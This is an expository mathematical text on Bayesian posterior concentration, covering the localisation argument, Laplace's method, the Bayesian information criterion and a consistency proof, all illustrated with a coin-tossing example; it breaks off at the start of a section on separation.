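# Posterior concentration near the true parameter: the localisation argument and its rate conditions

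## What does it mean for a posterior to concentrate?

Bayesian inference represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and updates that distribution as observations arrive. With enough observations, the updated distribution, called the posterior, usually narrows around a single value, which is known as posterior concentration. Theorems about concentration give that value and the speed at which the posterior narrows. Most of the proofs rely on localisation, which means showing that a small neighbourhood of the value contains nearly all of the posterior probability.

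### Prior, likelihood, evidence, posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|θ), one for each value of a parameter θ. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads and can take any value from 0 to 1. Let X_1, …, X_n be independent observations, where n is the sample size.

Before seeing the observations, the statistician chooses a prior π(θ), which is a probability distribution over the parameter values. The likelihood of θ is the probability of the observations under θ, that is, the product p(X_1|θ) × … × p(X_n|θ). (For continuous data it is a probability density.) Bayes' theorem combines the two:

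posterior(θ) = π(θ) × likelihood(θ) / evidence

The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the integral of the prior times the likelihood over all parameters. Dividing the prior times the likelihood by the evidence gives the posterior, which integrates to one. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the evidence.

In the coin example, a sequence of n tosses with h heads has likelihood θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h). Under a uniform prior, π(θ) = 1 for θ between 0 and 1, the evidence is h!(n−h)!/(n+1)!. The posterior is then Beta(h+1, n−h+1), where Beta(a, b) is the distribution with density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1).

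Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, treat the more general case of a Beta(a, b) prior. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the prior mean a/(a+b) and the observed share of heads h/n, with weights (a+b)/(a+b+n) and n/(a+b+n). The share h/n is also the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, the parameter value with the largest likelihood. Because the weight on the prior falls roughly as 1/n, a strong prior slows the posterior mean's approach to h/n but does not prevent it. With a Beta(50, 50) prior, which favours a fair coin, and 60 per cent heads, the posterior mean is 0.55 after 100 tosses and 0.599 after 10,000.

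### The true parameter and the excess loss

Writing the likelihood in exponential form makes it easier to see why the posterior narrows, but it requires a measure of how badly a parameter describes the data. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q is the distribution that generates the data and p is a candidate, the divergence is the average of log(q(X)/p(X)) over data X drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

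A model is correct if some parameter θ0 satisfies p(x|θ0) = q(x), where q is the source distribution. If no such parameter exists, the model is wrong, or misspecified, and θ0 instead denotes the parameter whose distribution has the smallest divergence from q. Here, "true parameter" refers to θ0 in both cases.

Suppose a statistician fits a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1 to waiting times, which are strongly skewed. The expected negative log-likelihood at θ is half the expected squared error plus a constant. So although the model has the wrong shape, the best θ is the true mean m of the waiting times, whatever their distribution, as long as its variance is finite.

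Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, explain why we can expect the posterior to settle at θ0 under a wrong model. For large samples the likelihood is largest near the points of minimal divergence, so the regions around those points collect most of the posterior mass. This intuition is not a proof. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that concentration under a wrong model requires more than the usual assumption that the prior puts some mass on every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the best distribution.

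The excess loss K(θ) is the expected log-likelihood lost per observation by using θ instead of θ0:

K(θ) = average over the source of log( p(X|θ0) / p(X|θ) )

K(θ) is zero at θ0, and positive elsewhere if θ0 is the unique optimum. Under a correct model, it equals the divergence of p(x|θ) from p(x|θ0). Under a wrong model, it is the divergence of p(x|θ) from the source minus the minimum such divergence, which is attained at θ0. In the waiting-time example, K(θ) = ½(θ − m)².

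Nobody observes K, because nobody knows the source. The observable counterpart, up to the unknown θ0, is the empirical excess loss K_n(θ), the average of the same log ratio over the n observations. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, builds his theory on this pair of functions. Dividing both the numerator of Bayes' theorem and the evidence by the likelihood at θ0, a number that does not depend on θ, gives

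posterior(θ) = π(θ) exp(−n K_n(θ)) / ∫ π(t) exp(−n K_n(t)) dt

The denominator is still the evidence, now divided by the likelihood at θ0. The sample size appears in the exponent. By the law of large numbers, K_n(θ) approaches K(θ) at each fixed θ. If a parameter has an excess loss of 0.01, its exponent averages −10 at n = 1,000 and −100 at n = 10,000, compared with 0 for θ0.

K_n is random, however, and it can be negative. If a coin with θ0 = 0.6 shows 58 heads in 100 tosses, then K_n(0.58) is about −0.0008, so 0.58 fits this sample slightly better than θ0 does. The maximum-likelihood estimate minimises K_n, and it rarely equals θ0.

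### Two ways to measure a neighbourhood

"Near θ0" can mean two things. A neighbourhood of radius δ_n contains the parameters within distance δ_n of θ0. If the unknown is a whole distribution, this is a distance between distributions. A neighbourhood of level ε_n contains the parameters with K(θ) at most ε_n. Both δ_n and ε_n may depend on the sample size n.

The Fisher information links the two. For a single parameter θ, the score s(x) is the slope of log p(x|θ) in θ at θ0, and the Fisher information I(θ0) is the average of s(X)² over data from p(x|θ0). For one coin toss with probability θ of heads, the score is 1/θ for heads and −1/(1−θ) for tails. Its average is zero and its average square is 1/θ + 1/(1−θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)), so at θ = 0.6 the information is about 4.17. Information adds up over independent observations, so for n tosses it is n/(θ(1−θ)). This is the reciprocal of the variance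 of the sample mean (*Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*, lecture text, 2025).

The conversion from radius to level is a second-order Taylor expansion. With Δ = θ − θ0,

log p(x|θ) = log p(x|θ0) + Δ s(x) + ½ Δ² s′(x) + smaller terms

where s′ is the second derivative of log p(x|θ) in θ at θ0. Now average over the source and change the sign, which turns the left side into K(θ). The term in Δ vanishes, because the average score is zero: the probabilities p(x|θ) sum to one for every θ, so the slope of their sum is zero. Under standard regularity conditions the average of −s′(X) is again the Fisher information. What remains is

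K(θ) ≈ ½ I(θ0) (θ − θ0)²

A level ε therefore corresponds to a radius of about √(2ε/I(θ0)), so ε is of the order of the squared radius. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) repeats these steps for several parameters, where the Fisher information becomes a matrix and the right-hand side becomes ½ ΔᵀI(θ0)Δ. Level neighbourhoods are then ellipsoids, long in the directions where the data carry little information.

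For the coin with θ0 = 0.6, the formula gives an excess loss of 0.0052 at a distance of 0.05, close to the exact values of 0.0051 at θ = 0.55 and 0.0054 at θ = 0.65. The formula is much less accurate further from θ0. At θ = 0.9 it gives 0.19, while the exact excess loss is 0.31.

The conversion also has conditions. If the model is wrong but θ0 lies in the interior of the parameter set, the average score at θ0 is still zero, because θ0 minimises the expected loss. But the factor in the quadratic form is then the curvature of K at θ0, which Watanabe equates with the Fisher information only when the model contains the source. If θ0 lies on the boundary, even the quadratic form can fail. For example, suppose the statistician allows only θ ≤ 0.5 while the coin has θ = 0.6. The closest parameter is 0.5, and just below it the excess loss grows like 0.4 × (0.5 − θ), in proportion to the distance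 rather than its square. The curvature must also be nonzero in every direction. Regular models, which have a single best parameter and an invertible Fisher information matrix, satisfy this requirement, but singular models do not.

The literature uses ε for both the level and the radius of a neighbourhood. In Watanabe, ε is a level, as in K(w) ≤ ε. In *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, 2000), ε_n is a radius, and the matching condition on the Kullback-Leibler divergence has the threshold ε_n². *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* (Castillo, 2024) also treats ε as a radius but takes the divergence over the whole sample, so the threshold is nε². *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) uses ε for a level in one theorem and for a radius in the next. Confusing the two puts the rate off by a square,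 because in a regular model a level of order 1/n and a radius of order 1/√n describe the same neighbourhood.

### A coin with 60 per cent heads

With the uniform prior again, suppose exactly 60 per cent of the tosses are heads. The table gives the posterior mass outside the interval from 0.55 to 0.65, under the exact Beta posterior and under a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and variance 0.24/n, the reciprocal of the information in n tosses.

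| Tosses n | Heads | Mass outside, Beta posterior | Mass outside, normal approximation | n × excess loss at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 51 |

At 100 tosses, nearly a third of the posterior mass is still outside the interval. At 1,000 tosses about one part in 800 is outside, and at 10,000 the amount is negligible. The last column, which gives the posterior density at 0.55 relative to its peak, shows why. This ratio is exp(−0.51), or 0.6, in the first row, exp(−5.1), or 0.006, in the second, and on the order of 10⁻²² in the third. Because the interval is fixed, the size of the exponent grows in proportion to n.

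### Consistency, contraction and shape

Concentration theorems come in three strengths. The weakest establish consistency, which means that for every fixed radius δ > 0, the posterior mass further than δ from θ0 tends to zero as n grows. The coin table illustrates this for δ = 0.05. Consistency doesn't specify a rate, so a posterior that needed a billion tosses to put nearly all its mass between 0.55 and 0.65 could still be consistent.

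Contraction lets the neighbourhood shrink as the sample size grows. In a common definition, which *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) states, a sequence of radii δ_n is a contraction rate if the posterior mass farther than M_n δ_n from the true parameter tends to zero for every sequence M_n that grows to infinity. The multiple has to grow because a fixed one can leave some mass outside. In the coin example the natural radius is 1/√n, and at any large n about 4 per cent of the mass lies beyond 1/√n and about 0.005 per cent beyond 2/√n. A contraction rate is not unique, because any sequence that shrinks more slowly than a valid δ_n is also valid. A theorem that proves a rate therefore guarantees only a minimum speed. According to *Sparse Priors*, the rate does not depend on the prior in models with finitely many parameters, but depends heavily on it in nonparametric models,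 where the unknown may be a whole function.

The strongest grade of concentration describes the posterior's shape inside the shrinking neighbourhood. In a regular, correct model, the posterior of √n(θ − θ̂) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/I(θ0), a result known as the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. The normal column in the coin table uses this approximation. It is good for most of the mass, but in the last row it is off by a factor of more than one and a half in the far tail. Researchers are still studying the conditions for such theorems. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces the usual smoothness assumptions with concavity of the log-likelihood and of the log prior, whether or not the model is correct.

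Even consistency is not guaranteed in a model with finitely many parameters. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) analyses a parametric model for which none of the classical sufficient conditions establishes consistency, and proves it by a different argument.

All of these are claims about data from a fixed source. The Bayesian calculation treats θ as random, but in the theorems θ0 is constant, the sample varies, and the posterior mass far from θ0 is small with probability tending to one. Castillo calls this the frequentist analysis of posterior distributions. An unlucky sample can still produce a posterior centred away from θ0. For example, a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 2.8 per cent of the time, and the posterior then centres near 0.6 or above although θ0 is 0.5.

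Fixing the source also makes the claim stronger than a 1949 result of Joseph Doob, who proved that the posterior is consistent except on a set of parameters with prior probability zero. Ghosal and colleagues observe that any particular source may belong to this exceptional set, so Doob's result does not establish consistency for it. Miller first proves concentration for arbitrary non-random sequences of functions in the exponent, then uses probability only to show that the functions arising from real samples meet the conditions.

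### Outside over inside

The localisation argument compares two integrals. Let B be a neighbourhood of θ0. The evidence cancels from the ratio of posterior masses, which leaves

mass outside B / mass inside B = ∫ outside B of π(θ) exp(−n K_n(θ)) dθ / ∫ over B of π(θ) exp(−n K_n(θ)) dθ

If this ratio tends to zero, so does the posterior mass outside B, so it is enough to bound the outside integral from above and the inside integral from below. Suppose K_n is at least c > 0 everywhere outside B. Since the prior integrates to one, the outside integral is at most exp(−nc). Suppose also that K_n is at most c/2 on a smaller neighbourhood within B with prior mass m > 0. The inside integral is then at least m exp(−nc/2), and the ratio is at most exp(−nc/2)/m, which vanishes exponentially fast. The bound outside B is the harder one to prove because it must hold for all distant parameters at once while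 K_n fluctuates with the data. In the simpler case where the function in the exponent is not random, Laplace's method gives the size of the inside integral almost exactly. Letting B shrink as n grows makes both c and m smaller, and the balance between them determines how narrow B can become.

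## How does Laplace's method reduce an integral to a neighbourhood of its peak?

When the function in the exponent is not random, the inside integral of the localisation ratio has a simple approximation. Consider

J(n) = ∫ g(θ) exp(−n f(θ)) dθ

where f has a single minimum, at a point θ* in the interior of the range. As n grows, exp(−n f(θ)) falls more and more steeply on both sides of θ*, until only the height and the curvature of the peak matter. In one dimension the result is

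J(n) ≈ g(θ*) exp(−n f(θ*)) √(2π / (n f″(θ*)))

For the evidence, g is the prior, f is the average negative log-likelihood and θ* is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The technique goes back to a memoir that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. According to Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, the memoir was the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, an older name for Bayesian reasoning. One of its applications was binomial estimation, the coin problem.

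### Splitting the integral

Let f have three continuous derivatives near θ*, with a = f″(θ*) > 0, and let g be continuous with g(θ*) > 0. Suppose also that outside any interval around θ*, f exceeds f(θ*) by at least some positive amount, and that the integral converges absolutely for some value of n. Write u = θ − θ* and split the range at |u| = δ_n, where δ_n shrinks to zero. Flajolet and Sedgewick's textbook *Analytic Combinatorics* divides the argument into three steps: neglecting the tails, approximating the centre, and completing the tails.

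The tails come first. Because f′(θ*) = 0, Taylor's theorem gives f(θ) − f(θ*) ≈ ½ a u² near the minimum. There is therefore a fixed radius r within which the weaker inequality f(θ) − f(θ*) ≥ ¼ a u² holds exactly. If G is the largest value of |g| within that radius, the part of the integral between δ_n and r is at most

G exp(−n f(θ*)) ∫ over |u| > δ_n of exp(−¼ n a u²) du = G exp(−n f(θ*)) n^(−1/2) ∫ over |w| > δ_n√n of exp(−¼ a w²) dw

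where w = u√n. The last integral is the tail of a bell curve, and it vanishes if δ_n√n tends to infinity, that is, if n δ_n² → ∞. (A cruder bound, the largest value in the tail times its length, would require n δ_n² to exceed a multiple of log n.) Beyond r, f exceeds f(θ*) by at least some c > 0, so that part is at most a constant times exp(−n f(θ*)) exp(−nc). Both parts are negligible next to the peak, whose contribution is of order exp(−n f(θ*)) n^(−1/2).

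In the centre, Taylor's theorem with remainder gives

n f(θ) = n f(θ*) + ½ n a u² + remainder, |remainder| ≤ n M |u|³ / 6

where M is the largest value of |f‴| near θ*. Within the radius δ_n the remainder is at most n M δ_n³ / 6. If n δ_n³ → 0, this bound tends to zero, and replacing f by its quadratic approximation changes the integrand by a factor that is uniformly close to 1. Since δ_n also tends to zero, g(θ) is uniformly close to g(θ*). The central integral is therefore approximately

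g(θ*) exp(−n f(θ*)) n^(−1/2) ∫ from −δ_n√n to δ_n√n of exp(−½ a w²) dw

The last step extends the limits of integration to ±∞. The added tails tend to zero because δ_n√n → ∞, and the complete Gaussian integral equals √(2π/a). This proves the formula.

### The window for the radius

The condition n δ_n² → ∞ means that δ_n is much larger than n^(−1/2). The condition n δ_n³ → 0 means that it is much smaller than n^(−1/3). The two leave a window:

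n^(−1/2) ≪ δ_n ≪ n^(−1/3)

δ_n can be any power of n with an exponent strictly between −1/2 and −1/3, and Flajolet and Sedgewick usually take δ_n = n^(−2/5). At n = 10⁶, δ_n must lie between 0.001 and 0.01, and their choice gives about 0.004. If f″(θ*) = 1, the peak has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the neighbourhood extends about four standard deviations to either side.

The next table follows this choice for several values of n, again with f″(θ*) = 1 and with |f‴| at most 1.

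| n | n^(−1/2) | δ_n = n^(−2/5) | n^(−1/3) | Gaussian mass beyond δ_n | Bound on the cubic remainder, n δ_n³/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.011 |
| 10⁹ | 0.00003 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0026 |

The mass outside the neighbourhood soon becomes negligible as n grows, but the bound on the cubic remainder falls only like n^(−1/5), and is still a quarter of a per cent when n is a billion. In their lecture slides *Saddle-Point Asymptotics*, Flajolet and Sedgewick ask whether such estimates require n to be in the "galactic" range. They answer that the method extends to a full series of corrections and that numerical checks are easy.

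In fact, the bound greatly overstates the error. The cubic term is an odd function of u, so to first order its contributions from the left and right of θ* cancel. What survives comes from the fourth derivative and from the square of the cubic term, and both effects are of order 1/n. Write f₂, f₃ and f₄ for the second, third and fourth derivatives of f at θ*. For constant g, the corrected formula multiplies the leading term by

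1 + (1/n) × ( 5 f₃² / (24 f₂³) − f₄ / (8 f₂²) )

and leaves an error of order 1/n².

Flajolet and Sedgewick illustrate this with the integral of (cos x)ⁿ from −π/2 to π/2. Here f(x) = −log cos x, which near zero is x²/2 + x⁴/12 plus smaller terms, so f₂ = 1, f₃ = 0 and f₄ = 2. The leading term is √(2π/n) and the correction factor is 1 − 1/(4n). At n = 10 the exact integral is 0.7731. The leading term gives 0.7927, 2.5 per cent too high, and the correction reduces this to 0.7728.

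### Why the upper limit belongs to the proof

The cosine integral also shows that the window can sometimes be wider than n^(−1/3). Its cubic term is zero, so the quadratic approximation holds uniformly as long as n δ_n⁴ → 0, and δ_n can approach order n^(−1/4). At n = 10⁶, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03, while n^(−1/3) is 0.01.

A different proof removes the upper limit altogether. Substitute w = u√n over the whole fixed neighbourhood |u| ≤ r, without any shrinking radius. Apart from the constant exp(−n f(θ*)) n^(−1/2), the integral becomes

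∫ over |w| ≤ r√n of g(θ* + w/√n) exp(−n [f(θ* + w/√n) − f(θ*)]) dw

At each fixed w, the integrand tends to g(θ*) exp(−½ a w²). By the quadratic lower bound from the first step, it never exceeds G exp(−¼ a w²). Since this bound has a finite integral and does not depend on n, the dominated convergence theorem implies that the integral converges to that of the pointwise limit. Its value is g(θ*) √(2π/a), the same leading term as before.

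This argument uses only two derivatives of f. Schillings, Sprungk and Wacker (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation*, likewise note that the leading term requires only a continuous g and a twice continuously differentiable f. However, the argument gives no convergence rate, since dominated convergence does not determine the size of the error at a particular n.

No proof can avoid the lower limit on δ_n. If δ_n = 2/√n and f″(θ*) = 1, about 4.6 per cent of the Gaussian integral lies outside the neighbourhood at every n. The neighbourhood captures all but a vanishing share of J(n) only if n δ_n² → ∞. A larger neighbourhood captures more, so the localisation itself puts no upper limit on δ_n.

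The bell curve no longer matches the integrand pointwise at distances greater than n^(−1/3) from the peak. With 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the peak is at 0.6 and n^(−1/3) is about 0.046, so 0.55 and 0.65 lie just beyond that distance. When both curves are scaled to the same peak height, the bell curve is too low by a factor of about 3 at 0.55 and too high by a factor of about 6 at 0.65. These errors barely affect the evidence, because the regions beyond those two points hold only about 10⁻²⁴ of it.

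### Several dimensions

With d parameters, the second derivative becomes the Hessian H, the d × d matrix of second partial derivatives of f at θ*. Near the minimum f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + ½ uᵀHu. Rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of H turns the Gaussian integral into a product of d one-dimensional integrals, one for each eigenvalue h, each equal to √(2π/(nh)). The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, so

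J(n) = g(θ*) exp(−n f(θ*)) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det H)^(−1/2) × (1 + O(1/n))

where O(1/n) stands for a relative error of at most a constant times 1/n. The factor n^(−d/2) is a volume. The peak has a width of order n^(−1/2) in each of the d directions.

Because this volume shrinks so fast, the integral becomes hard to compute numerically. One way to compute a posterior average is to draw parameters from the prior and weight each one by its likelihood. Schillings and colleagues show that the variance of this estimate grows like n^(d/2 − 1). With ten parameters, a hundredfold increase in n multiplies the variance by 10⁸, because almost none of the draws land on the peak. If the draws come instead from the Gaussian that Laplace's method fits to the peak, the error shrinks as n grows.

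This version of the theorem assumes three continuous derivatives of f to obtain the 1/n error, which is slightly too few. For example, f(u) = ½u² + |u|^3.5 has three continuous derivatives, but the relative error is of order n^(−3/4). Four continuous derivatives of f and two of g are enough for the 1/n error.

The other assumptions matter more in practice. Requiring f to stay above f(θ*) by a positive amount outside every neighbourhood of θ* is stronger than requiring a unique minimum. For example, let f(θ) = θ²/(1 + θ⁴), which is zero at θ = 0 and positive elsewhere but tends to zero as |θ| → ∞, and let g be the Cauchy density 1/(π(1 + θ²)). Replacing θ by 1/θ leaves both f and the Cauchy distribution unchanged, so exactly half of the integral comes from |θ| > 1 at every n. Laplace's formula accounts only for the peak at zero and therefore gives half the true value.

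The minimum must also lie in the interior. In the coin model restricted to θ ≤ 0.5, with 60 per cent heads, f has a slope of −0.4 at the endpoint. The likelihood then falls off exponentially from the endpoint, over a width of order 1/n instead of n^(−1/2). Its integral over the allowed range is about 0.5ⁿ/(0.4n). At n = 100 this gives 1.97 × 10⁻³², and the exact value is 1.66 × 10⁻³². If the minimum is in the interior but H is not invertible, the peak is wider in the flat directions, and the power of n changes again.

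### The evidence of the coin

The evidence for 60 heads in 100 tosses under a uniform prior is a good test of Laplace's method because its exact value is known. It is 60! × 40!/101!, or 1/(101 × C(100,60)), where C(100,60) is the number of ways to get 60 heads in 100 tosses. This comes to 7.203 × 10⁻³¹.

For Laplace's formula, g = 1 and

f(θ) = −0.6 log θ − 0.4 log(1 − θ)

The minimum of f is at θ* = 0.6, where f″ equals the Fisher information of one toss, 1/0.24. The height of the peak is exp(−100 f(0.6)) = 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰ = 5.908 × 10⁻³⁰. The width factor is √(2π × 0.24/100) = 0.1228. Their product, 7.256 × 10⁻³¹, is 0.73 per cent higher than the exact integral.

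The correction term accounts for nearly all of this difference. At 0.6 the third derivative is 6.94 and the fourth is 121.5, so the bracket in the correction factor is −0.736. Dividing by 100 gives a correction of −0.74 per cent, and the corrected value agrees with the exact one to within 0.01 per cent. The formula is already accurate at n = 100, even though the bounds in the proof are still poor at that sample size and the neighbourhood in the table above misses 11 per cent of the Gaussian mass.

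The accuracy depends on how the integrand is divided between g and f. With the Beta(50, 50) prior, the exact evidence is 1.525 × 10⁻³⁰. If g is the prior, its density at 0.6 is 1.077, and the formula gives 7.81 × 10⁻³¹, about half the true value. The formula treats g as constant across the peak, but this prior is about as narrow as the likelihood at n = 100.

The remedy is to move the prior into the exponent. Schillings and colleagues expand f(θ) − (1/n) log π(θ) around its minimum, which is the most probable parameter under the posterior. For the coin, that point is 109/198, or about 0.551, and the approximation is 1.530 × 10⁻³⁰, within 0.4 per cent of the exact value. Both versions have the same limit for large n because the prior's share of the exponent falls like 1/n.

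### The Bayesian information criterion

Taking the logarithm of the d-dimensional formula separates the terms that grow with n from those that do not. Let L̂ be the largest value of the likelihood, attained at θ̂. Then exp(−n f(θ̂)) = L̂ and

log evidence ≈ log L̂ − (d/2) log n + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H + log π(θ̂)

The term log L̂ typically grows in proportion to n, and (d/2) log n grows slowly. The last three terms stay bounded, provided that H, which depends on the data, settles down to a fixed invertible matrix. Dropping them leaves

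log evidence ≈ log L̂ − (d/2) log n

Multiplying log L̂ − (d/2) log n by −2 gives the Bayesian information criterion, d log n − 2 log L̂, which statisticians use to compare models, preferring lower values. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) extends the criterion with higher-order terms, including for models whose number of parameters grows with the sample size.

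The penalty (d/2) log n is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the peak's volume. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and the peak covers a share of the prior of order n^(−d/2). Each extra parameter multiplies that share by a factor of order n^(−1/2), so it must improve the fit enough to compensate. In the coin example with a uniform prior, the average likelihood is only about 12 per cent of the maximum.

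Dropping the bounded terms makes comparisons with other models less accurate. Suppose a second model fixes the coin at θ = 0.5. Its evidence is 0.5¹⁰⁰ = 7.889 × 10⁻³¹, slightly more than that of the model with a free θ.

| Method | Log evidence, free θ | Evidence for θ = 0.5 divided by evidence for free θ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −69.406 | 1.10 |
| Laplace's formula | −69.398 | 1.09 |
| Bayesian information criterion | −69.604 | 1.34 |

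Letting θ vary raises the log-likelihood by 2.01, but the criterion subtracts ½ log 100 = 2.30 for the extra parameter. All three methods narrowly favour the fair coin, although 60 heads would be an unusual result for one. The criterion overstates the support for the fair coin because it omits the term ½ log(2π × 0.24), or 0.21.

This error does not shrink with n. At 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses it is still 0.21, while the error of Laplace's formula has fallen to about 0.00007. The 0.21 error no longer affects the choice of model, because the free model's log-likelihood is higher by about 201 and the penalty is only 4.6. The omitted terms can reverse a decision only when two models are nearly tied.

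In this example, f stays the same as n grows only because the share of heads stays fixed. With real data, f and its minimum vary from sample to sample, so the limit requires a uniform version of the argument.

### What "saddle point" means

Many texts call Laplace's method a saddle-point approximation, although θ* is a minimum of f and a peak of the integrand. The term "saddle-point" comes from a related method for integrals along paths in the complex plane.

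Let F(z) = exp(h(z)), where h is differentiable in the complex sense. Near a point z₀ with h′(z₀) = 0,

h(z) ≈ h(z₀) + ½ h″(z₀)(z − z₀)²

In the direction where the quadratic term is real and negative, |F| falls on both sides of z₀. A right-angle turn multiplies z − z₀ by i and its square by −1, so |F| rises in the perpendicular direction. The surface of |F| is therefore shaped like a saddle and cannot have a local peak.

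For analytic functions, Cauchy's theorem lets us change the path between two endpoints without changing the integral. The method moves the path so that it crosses the saddle point z₀ in the direction of steepest descent. The absolute value of the integrand then has a single peak along the path, at z₀, and the three steps of Laplace's method apply. Flajolet and Sedgewick summarise this as "Saddle Point Method = Choice of Contour + Laplace's Method" (a contour is a path of integration). They repeat N. G. de Bruijn's comparison of the path to a road between villages in different valleys, which crosses the mountains at a pass.

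Their first worked example estimates 1/n!. By Cauchy's formula, this number is the integral of e^z/z^(n+1) around a circle about zero, divided by 2πi. On the positive real axis the integrand has a minimum at z = n + 1, but across the axis its absolute value has a maximum there. A circle of radius n passes close enough to that point. Writing z = n e^(iφ), with φ the angle from the real axis, gives

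1/n! = (eⁿ/nⁿ) × (1/2π) ∫ from −π to π of exp(n(e^(iφ) − 1 − iφ)) dφ

The exponent is −nφ²/2 − inφ³/6 plus smaller terms. Splitting at φ = n^(−2/5) satisfies the same two conditions as before, and the integral is asymptotic to √(2π/n). This gives Stirling's formula, 1/n! ≈ eⁿ/(nⁿ√(2πn)). At n = 10 the approximation to 1/n! is 0.8 per cent too high.

Physicists use the name more loosely, for almost any expansion of an integral around its dominant point, whether or not the integral is complex. In statistical physics, a typical integral runs over all configurations of a system, and the dominant configuration minimises the energy. Katsevich and Katsevich describe the mean-field approximation, a standard first estimate in that field, as the leading term of Laplace's method. Physicists call the corrections in powers of 1/n loop corrections. They usually check that the terms they discard are small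 in the case at hand, without proving a bound on the remainder. The classical theorem gives that bound for models with a fixed, finite number of variables.

### The Laplace principle

A cruder statement survives when most of these assumptions fail. For a set A of parameters, and provided that ∫ over A of exp(−f(θ)) dθ is finite, the Laplace principle states that

(1/n) log ∫ over A of exp(−n f(θ)) dθ → −(smallest value of f on A)

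where the "smallest value" ignores exceptional sets of zero volume. The principle needs no derivatives, no unique minimum and no interior point. In return it keeps only the exponential rate and loses every factor that is a power of n. For the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses, the rate alone gives 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, which is 8.2 times the true evidence.

The exponential rate is often enough to show that the posterior mass outside a fixed neighbourhood is negligible. When 60 per cent of the tosses are heads, the smallest excess loss outside the interval from 0.55 to 0.65 is 0.0051, at 0.55, so the posterior mass outside falls roughly like exp(−0.0051n). At n = 10,000 this estimate is about 25 times too large, but the true mass is 3 × 10⁻²⁴, so the error makes no practical difference. If the neighbourhood shrinks with n, however, the smallest excess loss outside it tends to zero. Whether the mass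 outside vanishes then depends on powers of n, which the rate leaves out.

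## Why does the posterior mass outside a fixed neighbourhood vanish?

The empirical excess loss K_n(θ) is random because it depends on the data, but a neighbourhood of fixed size doesn't require Laplace's precise formula. A crude upper bound on the integral outside the neighbourhood is already exponentially smaller than a crude lower bound on the evidence.

### The two bounds

Let B be a fixed neighbourhood of θ0. The proof has two premises:

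- Separation: for some η > 0, with probability one, K_n(θ) ≥ η at every θ outside B once n is large enough.
- Prior mass: for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of parameters with K(θ) < ε.

As in the outline of the localisation argument, separation bounds the outside integral by exp(−nη).

For the evidence, let A be the set of parameters with K(θ) < η/2, and let π(A) be its prior probability, which is positive. At each θ in A, the law of large numbers sends K_n(θ) to K(θ), which is below η/2. Therefore exp(n(η/2 − K_n(θ))) tends to infinity. The law holds with probability one at each single θ, and Fubini's theorem converts this into the statement that, with probability one, it holds at all θ in A except a set of prior probability zero. Fatou's lemma then implies that the integral of exp(n(η/2 − K_n(θ))) over A, weighted by the prior, also tends to infinity, so it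 eventually exceeds π(A). Multiplying by exp(−nη/2) gives

evidence ≥ ∫ over A of π(θ) exp(−nK_n(θ)) dθ ≥ exp(−nη/2) π(A)

The posterior mass outside B is the outside integral divided by the evidence, so for all large n

posterior mass outside B ≤ exp(−nη/2) / π(A)

Since the right-hand side tends to zero, the posterior is consistent. Nothing in the proof requires the model to contain the source.

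The bound can be very loose. For the coin with θ0 = 0.6, a uniform prior, B from 0.55 to 0.65, and a sample with exactly 60 per cent heads, K_n equals K and separation holds with η = 0.005. The parameters with K below 0.0025 have prior probability 0.069. At 1,000 tosses the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. At 10,000 tosses it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the actual posterior mass outside B is 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

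The level η/2 is a convenient choice. Any level β below η gives the bound exp(−n(η − β)) divided by the prior probability that K(θ) < β, and taking β = 0.0005 lowers the bound at 10,000 tosses to 9 × 10⁻¹⁹. For one-parameter models, Fu and Kass (1988) found the exact exponent in *The Exponential Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*. Under smoothness and convexity conditions, the posterior mass more than ε above the posterior's peak is exp(−n(K(θ0 + ε) + o(1))), where o(1) tends to zero. The mass more than ε below the peak has the same form, with θ0 − ε in place of θ0 + ε.

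### Keeping the loss high outside

Separation is the harder premise to establish, because the law of large numbers applies to one θ at a time. With infinitely many parameters, for every n there could be some θ, possibly a different one each time, at which K_n is far below K.

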